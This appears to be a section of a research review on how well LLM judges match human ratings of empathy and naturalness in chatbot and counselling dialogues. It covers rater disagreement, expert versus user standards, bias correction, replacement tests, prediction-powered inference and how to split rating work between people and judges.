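Averaging several people's ratings removes mistakes, but it also removes real differences in what people want. In Festor and colleagues' first study, differences between readers accounted for 27% to 32% of the variation in scores, and differences between texts for only 19% to 22%. When texts account for about 20% of the variation, one reader's score has a reliability of roughly 0.2, and averaging the scores of 15 readers raises it to about 0.8.

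Some of the disagreement is plainly error. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454 after checking that they had paid attention, knew who had supposedly written the reply and could summarize the patient's question. Zhao dropped 66 of 348 for failing an attention check. Other disagreement comes from misunderstanding the rubric. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, when experts considered a supporter dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding in 48% of conversations. The experts never contradicted each other in this way.

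But the crowdworkers in that example may have been reporting how they would react to the remark. If half the people who receive a reply would give it a 5 and the other half a 1, its average is 3, the same as for a bland reply that everyone finds acceptable, but a developer would want to treat the two replies differently. Hong and colleagues' Korean participants were divided in this way over GPT-4o's empathy.

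Suh and colleagues found that how much empathy users want depends partly on who they are and what they need. People wanted more empathy for personal problems than for information tasks, but this difference was smaller among those who tend to manage their emotions by rethinking a situation. Users marked empathy as irrelevant for more than half of all replies. A judge that must score every reply from 1 to 5 will therefore score many replies on a quality the user didn't want.

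Researchers can separate error from information by asking the same people again later. A rater who changes from 2 to 5 for no reason is adding noise, while one who gives a 2 both times has a stable opinion that others don't share. Researchers can also check whether disagreement follows a known trait. In both of Festor and colleagues' studies, people with a more positive attitude to AI saw more empathy in the texts. Empathy ratings may therefore partly reflect the audience, which an average hides if the raters happen to be AI enthusiasts.

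Culture could be an important source of such differences, but the evidence is limited. *Practicing with Language Models* recruited only in the United States and leaves open whether feeling heard varies between cultures. Hong and colleagues worked in Korea, and She and colleagues worked in Japan, but the two studies used different conversations and questions, so their results can't show whether Koreans, Japanese and Americans would rate the same reply differently.

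### Choosing a standard

People who favour an expert standard see empathic communication as a skill with recognized good and bad practice. Experts can spot a dismissive remark that sounds friendly. A counsellor trainer also needs to know whether a trainee used the skill, even if a grateful client would have forgiven its absence. Experts can also be stricter than recipients when a chatbot is doing harm, since a person whose delusions it encourages may well feel deeply understood.

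The argument for a user standard is that empathy is meant to make someone feel understood, and only the recipient knows whether it did. If experts' scores barely agree with recipients', as the 0.11 suggests, then a reply that experts approve may not be empathic at all.

But users don't provide a single standard either. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) states its main result in its title, and Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. The same user could therefore rate a chatbot's empathy higher and still choose a human.

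The third position is to report a judge's agreement with experts and with recipients separately. This takes more work, because recipients have to rate their conversations while they still remember them, and it isn't possible for dialogues between two models. It also doesn't settle what to do when the two groups disagree. But experts and recipients agree so little in the data available that neither group's ratings can substitute for the other's. A kappa of 0.6 with experts supports the claim that a judge recognizes good technique, but ratings from users are needed to show that its scores match how users feel.

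## What makes a judge better at rating these qualities?

Several methods can bring a judge's ratings closer to those of whichever raters a developer picks as the standard. Nearly all of these methods need some human ratings, and researchers have measured the gains from some more thoroughly than from others.

### Narrower questions about visible behaviour

A developer can ask the judge about several things the supporter did or didn't do, rather than how empathic a reply is. Kumar and colleagues' questionnaire, Lend an Ear, has three questions about good behaviour and three about bad.

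On questions like these, a cheap judge can do about as well as an expensive one. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as its judge and measured the model's agreement with Kumar and colleagues' three experts using weighted kappa.

| Question | Pairs of experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts | gpt-oss-120b with the experts |
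|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

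The two judges have nearly the same averages but different weak spots. Compared with Gemini, gpt-oss-120b did worst at rating encouraging elaboration, which should be the easiest behaviour to see in a transcript.

Two other studies also got fairly good agreement by splitting up the question. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) divided empathy into four parts and reports intraclass correlations from 0.60 for emotional reactions to 0.75 for interpretation. The human raters were psychology students, not clinicians. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a Qwen model and a Claude model judge how far a reply soothes, reframes or endorses. Their kappas with the average of two clinically trained experts were between 0.63 and 0.72. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing, so naming a quality precisely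 doesn't guarantee that people will agree on it.

None of these three studies shows how much splitting the question helped. Measuring that would require the same judge to rate the same conversations with one broad question and then with several narrow ones. The closest test for empathy, by She and colleagues on Japanese dialogues, found no consistent gain. The evidence for splitting is stronger for naturalness. GPT-5 identified the human in Turing-test transcripts more accurately after Hasan and colleagues had it rate 32 traits and trained a classifier on the ratings.

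A narrower rating question may no longer measure empathy. Raters can easily agree on how many open questions a therapist asked, but a therapist can ask many of them and understand very little. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the experts all rated the reply "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" as weak exploration, because it was superficial and handed the work of support back to the person asking for it. A crowdworker gave it the highest score, and it would also do well on a simple count of open questions.

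It is also unclear how to combine a judge's answers to separate questions. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, the gap between an LLM's total scores for two conversations predicted how often people agreed with it about which was more empathic, but the gaps on the six individual behaviours didn't. The behaviours may overlap too much for any one to predict agreement, or readers may respond to several behaviours together. Either way, a developer shouldn't keep only the question that is easiest to score.

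### Examples scored by experts

A judge's prompt can include conversations that experts have already scored. Kumar and colleagues gave each judge three such examples from the same dataset as the conversation it had to rate. The examples show what a 2 or a 4 looks like and make the judge's answer more likely to fit the scale.

The researchers compared this with asking the judge to reason step by step. These figures are averages of the kappas for the 21 questions in a supplementary comparison, where Gemini did slightly worse than in the main results.

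| Judge | Scored examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Examples and reasoning work almost equally well on average, but there are large differences in some cases. On Lend an Ear, all three judges did better with examples, and GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.46 with examples and 0.26 with reasoning. On Perceived Empathy, GPT-4o and Claude did better with reasoning. Every version of the prompt included at least one of the two, so we can't determine from this comparison how much the examples added.

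Lu and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples, and found that examples improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's naturalness ratings, though not for model-written replies. Smaller models seem to benefit less. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) tested prompts with zero, one and three examples on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For eight of ten qualities, including empathy, the best prompt had no examples.

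Longer instructions don't always help either. Subasic and colleagues gave their judges the full guidelines their human annotators had used, and agreement was slightly lower than with a prompt of a few lines.

A more ambitious approach is to have a model work out the rules behind the examples. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from 50 cases that experts had scored for human-likeness. An LLM used them to draft a rubric of 15 to 25 weighted qualities. A judge then scored the cases with the rubric, and other LLM agents traced each disagreement with the experts to a flaw in the wording. The rubric was then revised, and the process repeated until the judge matched the experts on 85% of the quality scores, or 90% for a separate list of fatal faults such as invented facts. To keep the rubric from fitting only these cases, the researchers capped its length and accepted a change only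 if it also fixed other disagreements of the same kind.

Lin and colleagues report that the resulting judge agrees with people substantially better than existing methods do. But they tuned the rubric only on replies that the experts scored unanimously, which were only about half of the total. For the rest, Lin and colleagues require only that the judge give a score that a reasonable person might give. That is fair because those replies have no single right score, but it is a much easier test to pass.

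### Correcting the level

When a judge is too generous, the easiest fix is to have people score a sample and subtract the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs from all the judge's scores. For example, a judge that scores 1.2 points too high on average would have 1.2 points subtracted from every score.

| Conversation | People | Judge | Judge after subtracting 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
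| B | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The correction makes the judge's average match people's and cuts the typical error from 1.2 points to 0.72. It also makes a cutoff more meaningful. If the developer keeps conversations that score at least 3, only D and E pass after the correction, whereas all five passed before. But the correction doesn't change the order of the conversations or the correlation with people's ratings, which stays at 0.76. The judge still scores A, the coldest conversation, above B.

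This remedy needs few human ratings. If a judge's errors on single conversations vary by about 0.9 points, as Claude's did on empathy in Badawi and colleagues' study, 50 human-rated conversations are enough to estimate its average bias to within about 0.25 points.

*MELISSA* tested level correction on 100 AI-conducted technical interviews that experts had scored. Correcting the bias cut the error by more than half without retraining the judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did better with the correction than the larger Claude 3.5 did without it. An optional step in which the system audited its own scores gave mixed results because it often changed correct scores. The researchers conclude that judges struggle mostly with the scale, not with telling good from bad.

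That conclusion may not apply to empathy, because level correction would leave most of Claude's error on single replies in Badawi and colleagues' data. It is probably easier to rank candidates' technical answers by soundness than to rank replies by warmth.

A single correction also assumes that the judge's scores are off by the same amount for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated o3-pro's dialogues and underrated those of two smaller models, and subtracting one number from all its scores would leave the exaggerated gap between o3-pro and the smaller models unchanged. A separate correction for each model would fix that, but only by replacing the judge's average for each model with the human average, so the ranking would come from the human ratings.

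### Combining judges

Averaging several judges removes the errors that they make independently. If each judge is typically off by one point and their errors are unrelated, the average of three is off by about 0.58. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of k judges is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If judges' errors correlate at ρ = 0.7, the average of three judges is off by 0.89 points and the average of a hundred by 0.84, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Judges do seem to share errors. In Samanta and colleagues' group chats, they agreed with each other far more than with people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the average of several judges had a correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings of deference across single samples.

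Subasic and colleagues had more success by combining different kinds of evidence and using human ratings to set the weight of each. They used UPHELD, their dataset of professionally written dialogues with human ratings of models' alternative turns. The paper gives inconsistent counts of those ratings, from 36,000 to more than 150,000.

The mixture combines 12 scores for each alternative. Eight come from older automatic methods that compare the alternative with the writer's turn, by shared words or closeness in meaning. The other four come from LLM judges with different prompts. A small statistical model, trained on human ratings, turns the 12 scores into a prediction. The researchers tested three such models on parts of UPHELD held back from training, then on two other collections without retraining. These are the correlations with human ratings.

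| Method | Content, UPHELD | Style, UPHELD | Style, LLM Arena | Style, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best LLM judge | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Best older method | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Subasic and colleagues put the gain from mixing at about 30%. In the table, the random forest beats the best single score by 9% on content and 49% on style, but its performance drops sharply on new data, which suggests that it learned peculiarities of UPHELD. The support vector machine gains less on UPHELD but holds up on other data, so it would be the safer choice.

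In the linear regression, closeness in meaning was a more significant predictor than the LLM judges' scores. The judges were at a disadvantage on style because none of the four prompts printed in the paper asks about it. Three ask whether the two turns convey the same thing, and the fourth asks whether the text seems natural and human. Still, the judges did no better on style when given the annotators' guidelines, which do ask about it (0.21).

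This method needs a human-written turn to compare with, which a developer rating a new conversation doesn't have. In UPHELD, people also rated whether the reply was a reasonable way to continue, which needs no comparison. The judges' correlations with people on that rating were between 0.00 and 0.13. The random forest reached 0.52 on UPHELD but only 0.18 and 0.04 on the other two collections. People found most replies reasonable, so there was little variation to predict.

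### Judges trained on human ratings

A developer with enough human ratings can train a model to predict them directly. Elizabeth and colleagues did this for DSTC-12, a 2025 competition in scoring whole conversations between people and chatbots on ten qualities. Their systems included a regression model with 395 million parameters and a small classifier that turns a dialogue into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks one of nine score levels. They also prompted ordinary language models, and the organizers supplied a prompted Llama model as a baseline. The table gives each system's correlation with human empathy ratings.

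| System | Development data | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.35 | -0.17 |
| Regression model | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Prompted language model | 0.30 | -0.08 |
| Organizers' baseline | | 0.06 |

The competition ranked systems by the absolute value of the correlation, so Elizabeth and colleagues could list empathy among the classifier's successes. A correlation of -0.17 means that the classifier tended to give higher scores to less empathic conversations. With at most 120 test dialogues, though, all four results are compatible with no relationship. Averaged over the ten qualities, the baseline beat all of the team's systems.

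Some of the trouble comes from the training data. The researchers had only 185 dialogues, each rated by one annotator, to split between training and development. They added two older collections that had no empathy ratings, so they used ratings of the chatbot's likeability instead. The scales also changed, with empathy rated from 1 to 12 in the training data and from 1 to 10 in the test.

The regression model fell from 0.79 to -0.10 on relevance. Relevance was supposed to be scored from 0 to 100 in the training data, but most scores were between 6 and 10, so some annotators were probably using a ten-point scale. The model may have reached 0.79 partly by recognizing which dialogues came from which annotators, which would not help on new data.

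Clean training labels can help a judge a good deal. Tang, Liu and colleagues (*RankJudge*, 2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on equal-sized sets of judging examples. The copy trained on the easiest examples, which had the fewest doubtful labels, scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest. The two sets differed in difficulty as well as label quality, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

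Larger trained judges, called reward models, learn from people's choices between replies. Lin and colleagues point out that these models agree with people less on subjective qualities than on others. They are also hard to fix, because nobody can directly see what they have learned to reward, and retraining may replace a known bias with an unknown one.

### Newer and reasoning models

Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each judge saw two conversations about the same document, one with a single planted flaw, such as forgetting an earlier instruction or contradicting an earlier turn. To get credit, the judge had to choose the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first by a clear margin. Weaker judges chose the label "evasion" too often, and the weakest chose it about 42 percentage points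 more often than it was correct.

More thinking didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 1,700 tokens per comparison, while several mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000. Opus 4.7 wrote only 549 and ranked below Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote four new prompts for Opus 4.7, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none raised it to Opus 4.6's level. They conclude that developers are better off switching judges than continuing to rewrite prompts.

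Another result weakens that conclusion. GPT-5.5 had written all the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, Opus rose from 11th place to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. So part of the apparent lack of ability probably came from judging another model's text. A developer who wants a judge for a particular chatbot should test it on that chatbot's conversations.

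The planted flaws are also easier to define than coldness or stiffness, on which newer models have had mixed results. GPT-5.5 was good at telling people from machines, but GPT-5.2 barely agreed with people about group chats, and reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 were poor at detecting missing empathy in Mendonça and colleagues' test. Lukassen and colleagues tested models from the second half of 2026, but only for biases, and didn't compare the models' ratings of empathy or naturalness with people's.

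A newer judge is therefore worth trying, but its release date is a poor reason to trust it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) still used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to score the empathy of counselling replies, because the researchers had compared five candidates with human ratings and chosen it on that basis.

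## How should people and judges divide the work?

Most proposals have the judge evaluate first and people second. Meng and colleagues want LLM judges to filter generated counselling sessions before experts rate empathy and naturalness. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, suggests having judges rank replies in bulk while people check the most important or risky cases. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a looser arrangement as common practice, in which software scores every conversation and people periodically audit a sample.

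### What a filter lets through

A judge that isn't very accurate can still save time as a filter. GLM-5's Progress scores had a correlation of 0.54 with people's. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and a developer keeps the half of the sessions that the judge scores higher, about 68% of those would also be in the half that people scored higher, compared with 50% for a random choice. An expert who needs 100 sessions from the half that people scored higher would read about 147 instead of 200. For Empathy, with a correlation of 0.03, the expert would still read about 196.

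GPT-5-Nano gave session 111, in which the therapist praised the same plan three times in a row, a 4 for Depth and a 5 for everything else, so it would pass almost any cutoff. Experts would catch it if they read every session that passed, but with 6,000 sessions, far too many may pass for them to read. A stricter cutoff could make things worse. The judge gave the good session, 769, only a 4 for Progress, so a developer who kept only sessions with a 5 for Progress would discard it and keep session 111.

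Good sessions that a filter rejects go unnoticed unless people check the rejected sessions too. Suppose a judge passes 1,000 of 6,000 sessions, and experts rate a random 60 from each side. They rate 40 of the 60 passed sessions as good, and 20 of the 60 rejected ones. Passed sessions are twice as likely to be good as rejected ones, but the filter threw away about 1,667 good sessions and kept only about 667.

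That loss may not matter to someone who can generate more sessions for a few cents each. It matters more if the rejected sessions were good in a different way. A judge that favours long replies, for example, would leave a collection full of long-winded therapists. The experts' average for the passed sessions is also a poor measure of the generator's quality, because the judge selected those sessions. With expert ratings of both passed and rejected sessions, the developer can calculate the overall share of good sessions by weighting each group by its size. Here that gives (1,000 × 67% + 5,000 × 33%) / 6,000, or about 39%.

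### A protocol

A developer who wants to know which ratings a judge can take over has to find out for each quality separately. The steps are:

1. Define each quality and describe what each score means, with examples.
2. Draw about 100 dialogues at random and have at least two people, preferably three or more, rate them independently.
3. Measure how well those people agree on each quality.
4. Have the judge score the same dialogues, and test it on each quality.
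5. Assign each quality to the judge, to the judge with human correction, or to people.
6. Repeat the test when the judge or the chatbot changes.

The first step deserves more effort than it usually gets, even for qualities that look easy to count. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had three trained people rate customer-service calls handled by AI, including how many turns the agent took to recover after mishearing the customer. For one set of 40 telecom calls, the raters' averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns. A judge can't match human counts if people disagree about what to count.

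The pilot dialogues should come from the chatbots that the developer wants to evaluate. If the developer used some of these dialogues to improve the judge's prompt, the test in step 4 should use different ones, because the prompt will look better on dialogues it was adjusted to fit than on new ones.

Human agreement is the standard for LLM judges, but the comparison is fair only if people and judges are scored against the same target. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that the usual comparison with pooled human labels often made LLM judges look as good as people or better. When people and judges had a matched baseline, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

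### Can the judge replace a rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that turns this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how closely the judge and that rater each match the remaining raters.

Suppose three experts give a dialogue 4, 4 and 2 for empathy, and the judge gives it a 5. The distances in the table are root mean squared errors, which give more weight to large gaps than small ones.

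| Expert left out | Expert's score | Scores of the other two | Expert's distance from them | Judge's distance from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 and 2 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| B | 4 | 4 and 2 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| C | 2 | 4 and 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

On this dialogue, the judge does worse than A and B but better than C. The researcher repeats this comparison for every dialogue, then calculates how often the judge was closer than each expert and how often the expert was closer than the judge, counting ties for both.

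Because the judge is so much cheaper, the test gives it an allowance of 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against skilled raters and 10 against crowdworkers. For example, if the judge was at least as close as the expert on 70% of dialogues, and the expert was at least as close as the judge on 80%, the judge is within the allowance. A statistical test is then used to check whether that result could be due to chance. The judge may replace human raters if, after a correction for running several tests, it beats at least half of them with this allowance.

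A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces. This may be acceptable for ranking chatbots on informativeness, but a developer checking a chatbot for people in crisis should set a smaller allowance or require the judge to beat every expert.

Calderon and colleagues' results show why the test has to cover each quality separately. One of their datasets contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o beat three of the four experts and passed when all ten questions were tested together. When each question was tested separately, all six judges did well on sensitivity, but only one or two passed on five other questions. None passed on the other four, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A developer who ran only the combined test would have let GPT-4o rate four qualities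 on which it had failed.

The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 dialogues, so it can't be applied to Meng and colleagues' sessions, which only two people rated. It also requires the same people to rate the whole set, which is often impractical with crowdworkers.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that second requirement. For each dialogue, it draws three human ratings, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. It repeats this with many random draws. The judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than about 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04.

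Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with each judge's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 items were usually enough.

Their results don't support trusting a judge simply because a quality is clear to people. Human agreement was highest on the Loneliness dataset, at 0.90, but every judge failed there, and replacing one person with a judge lowered agreement to 0.61 at best. In the counselling study, people agreed most on Adherence, but the judges barely agreed with them.

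Passing the test means little when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with human disagreement. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

A judge can also pass the test by matching the majority of raters, even if it disagrees with a minority. If a reply comforts most people but offends a particular group, a judge that misses the offence may still pass. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three ratings of each dialogue from that group.

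### Assigning each quality

After the pilot, how to divide the work for each quality depends mostly on how well people agree with each other and how closely the judge's ratings match theirs.

| Result of the pilot | Who should rate the quality |
|---|---|
| People barely agree with each other | Nobody yet. Rewrite the definition, or report the range of opinions instead of one score |
| The judge passes the replacement test | The judge, with occasional human checks |
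| The judge fails, but its scores partly follow people's | The judge for every dialogue and people for a random sample, if the developer needs only an average |
| The judge's scores are nearly unrelated to people's | People |

The evidence isn't good enough to leave any of the six counselling qualities to the judge alone. Progress belongs in the third row, and Depth probably does too. Empathy belongs in the last row. So do Naturalness, Coherence and Adherence, though GLM-5's scores for these three were slightly more closely related to people's scores.

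The same quality can belong in different rows depending on the purpose. With human correction, the judges in Badawi and colleagues' study could compare chatbots on Empathy, but people would still have to find the individual cold replies. The judges could reasonably compare chatbots on Informativeness without human help, because they ranked the chatbots well and their scores were close to the experts' on average. People should still judge Safety.

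Badawi and colleagues sort their results by how precisely they could estimate each judge's consistency with the experts. On this basis, they rate 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality as good, including three of the four judges on Guidance and three on Informativeness. They rate all four judges as moderate on Empathy and poor on Safety. Precision is worth checking, but it doesn't show that a judge is good enough, because a study could also establish precisely that a judge is bad.

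### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap machine scores with a few human ratings to estimate an average. It suits the third row of the table. The judge scores all N dialogues, and people rate n of them, chosen at random. The plain version is

estimate = judge's average over all N + average of (human score − judge's score) over the n

Suppose a judge gives 6,000 sessions an average of 4.4 for naturalness. People also rated 120 of those sessions, and their scores averaged 1.2 points lower than the judge's scores for the same 120. The estimated human average for all 6,000 is 4.4 − 1.2, or 3.2.

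This is the familiar correction for a judge that scores too generously, with a margin of error added. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for yes-or-no labels that the estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the estimate's precision.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) points out. The uncertainty depends on how much the gap between human and judge scores varies across dialogues, and a judge whose scores are mostly noise makes that gap vary more. If the judge's scores vary as much as people's, the plain version helps only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5.

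The weighted version avoids most of this problem by relying on the judge only as much as it deserves:

estimate = human average over the n + w × (judge's average over all N − judge's average over the n)

The best weight w is the correlation between the judge's and people's scores, multiplied by the spread of people's scores and divided by the spread of the judge's. With a correlation of 0.54 and equal spreads, w is 0.54. Suppose people give the 120 sessions an average of 3.90 for progress, while the judge gives them an average of 4.70 and all 6,000 sessions an average of 4.60. The 120 therefore seem slightly better than usual, so the estimate drops to 3.90 + 0.54 × (4.60 − 4.70), or about 3.85. If the correlation were 0, w would also be 0 and the estimate would be the human average.

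Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, give the variance of this estimate, which is the square of its typical error. When N is much larger than n, it is approximately

variance = (variance of human scores / n) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's and people's scores. The judge therefore reduces the variance by the square of the correlation. Put another way, n human ratings with the judge's help do the work of n / (1 − r²) without it.

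The table applies this to GLM-5's correlations with people in the counselling study. The last column assumes that the judge's scores vary as much as people's.

| Quality | Correlation | Number of human ratings that 120 are worth, weighted version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.54 | 169 | 130 |
| Depth | 0.31 | 133 | 87 |
| Naturalness | 0.17 | 124 | 72 |
| Adherence | 0.17 | 124 | 72 |
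| Coherence | 0.13 | 122 | 69 |
| Empathy | 0.03 | 120 | 62 |

For Progress, adding the judge's scores narrows the margin of error by about 16%, as much as 49 extra human ratings would. For Empathy, the judge's scores don't reduce the number of human ratings needed, and the plain version would waste about half of the human ratings.

These figures depend on uncertain correlations. With 120 sessions, the true correlation for Progress could plausibly be from 0.40 to 0.66, so the 120 ratings could be worth 143 to 210 ratings. The uncertainty makes little difference for Empathy, because even a true correlation of 0.21, near the top of the plausible range, would make 120 ratings worth only 125.

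The correlations also pool sessions from six models. A developer who wants the average for one model needs the correlation within that model's sessions. That correlation may be lower, because part of the pooled one can come from the judge distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted version can do worse than ignoring the judge, because the weight has to be estimated from the same few human ratings. If the scores follow a bell curve, weighting helps only when the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human ratings. For 120 ratings the threshold is 0.09, so using the judge's Empathy scores would make the estimate slightly worse. It rises to 0.24 for 20 ratings, the number of sessions per model that people rated in Meng and colleagues' study. Developers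 with few ratings most need the judge's help, but they also need a judge whose scores correlate more strongly with human ratings.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same ratings to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. A standard remedy is to split the human-rated dialogues in half, choose the weight on one half and make the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This raises the threshold for 120 ratings to 0.13.

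A developer comparing several chatbots needs human ratings for each, since a judge may overrate one chatbot more than another. Emmenegger and colleagues used data from other comparisons to improve each estimate. GPT-5-mini and human annotators rated how much chatbots' answers about the 2024 US election changed when the chatbots were told something about the user. For each comparison, the researchers learned the relationship between the model's scores and people's from the other comparisons, then corrected the estimate with that comparison's own human ratings. This narrowed the margins of error when human ratings were scarce. The method can help only if the relationship is curved, for instance if people make distinctions among dialogues the judge scores between 4 and 5 but not among those it scores between 1 and 3. If the judge is too generous by a constant amount, the weighted version already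 corrects for that.

Prediction-powered inference can estimate how natural a chatbot's dialogues are on average, but it doesn't improve the judge's score for any single dialogue, so it can't fix a filter that relies on those scores.

### How many human ratings to collect

The same formula can be used to plan a study. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many expert ratings a study needs and keeps those ratings in the final estimate. Kim objects to the usual practice of discarding the ratings after validating the judge and relying on the judge alone.

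In one of Kim's examples, a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. If the judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in human ratings and the judge scores 2,000 items, the study needs only 65. Having the judge score more items lowers that number further, but never below 60.

That example assumes a much better judge than the one in the counselling study, because a judge needs a correlation of 0.84 to explain 70% of the variation. With GLM-5's correlation for Progress and 6,000 sessions, the same formula gives 143 ratings instead of 200. For Empathy, it still gives 200.

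Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings on items where the judge predicts human scores poorly. Suppose there are 1,000 items, and the judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in human scores for half of them and 30% for the other half. The cheapest plan has people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second. But in Kim's calculations, dividing the work this way saves at most 13%, and often only about 2%, compared with rating the same share of each half.

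Kim suggests that the groups could be different qualities of empathic communication, but this would save less effort than it seems to, because most of the work in rating a dialogue is reading it. If experts have to read 120 sessions to rate empathy, they can rate progress at the same time with little extra effort, so using the judge for progress would mainly make the average more precise.

Kim advises planning with a low estimate of the judge's ability, because a small pilot can easily make a judge look too good. The calculation assumes human ratings are a sound standard, and Kim says extending it to multi-turn conversations needs more work.

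*The RAT* (2026) measured how much a judge's labels added to human ones for systems that look up documents to answer questions. It started with 200 human-rated samples and added labels from GPT-4o-mini. The judge often accepted wrong answers, so each of its labels added little information, and even large numbers of them couldn't replace a modest amount of human rating. The judge was a small model from 2024, and checking an answer is a different task from rating warmth, so the result doesn't settle how much a stronger judge would add for dialogue. Meng and colleagues didn't compare their hybrid protocol with full human rating, but their 120 human-rated sessions would allow a small trial. A developer could hide some of the human ratings, estimate each average from the rest plus the judge's scores, and measure how far the estimates fall from the averages of all the human ratings.

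### Choosing the dialogues that people rate

The simplest safe choice is to have people rate a random sample of the dialogues. If they rate only the ones that look interesting or that the judge ranks highest, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

The developer can sample some dialogues more heavily than others, as long as each dialogue's chance of selection is known. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) divides each human correction by that chance. In the earlier example, experts rated 60 of the 1,000 sessions that passed the filter and 60 of the 5,000 that it rejected. A passed session had a 6% chance of selection and a rejected one 1.2%, so each rating of a rejected session counts five times as much.

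A developer can therefore send more dialogues to people where the judge seems least reliable, such as those on which two judges disagree. Every dialogue must still have some chance of selection, because a rule that sent only uncertain cases to people would have missed session 111, where GPT-5-Nano's scores showed no sign of uncertainty.

Occasional audits need enough dialogues to catch rare failures. If 5% of the dialogues that a judge passes are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are bad, the sample needs about 300 dialogues for the same chance. Small audits can catch common problems such as stiff phrasing but are a poor way to find rare replies that could hurt someone.

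### Ties and scores that don't apply

People comparing two dialogues should be able to call a tie, as Samanta and colleagues' raters often did. Otherwise, people with no preference have to pick one at random, and that choice looks like a real preference.

Judges rarely declare ties, but a developer can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. For prediction-powered inference, the developer can score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0 without changing the formulas.

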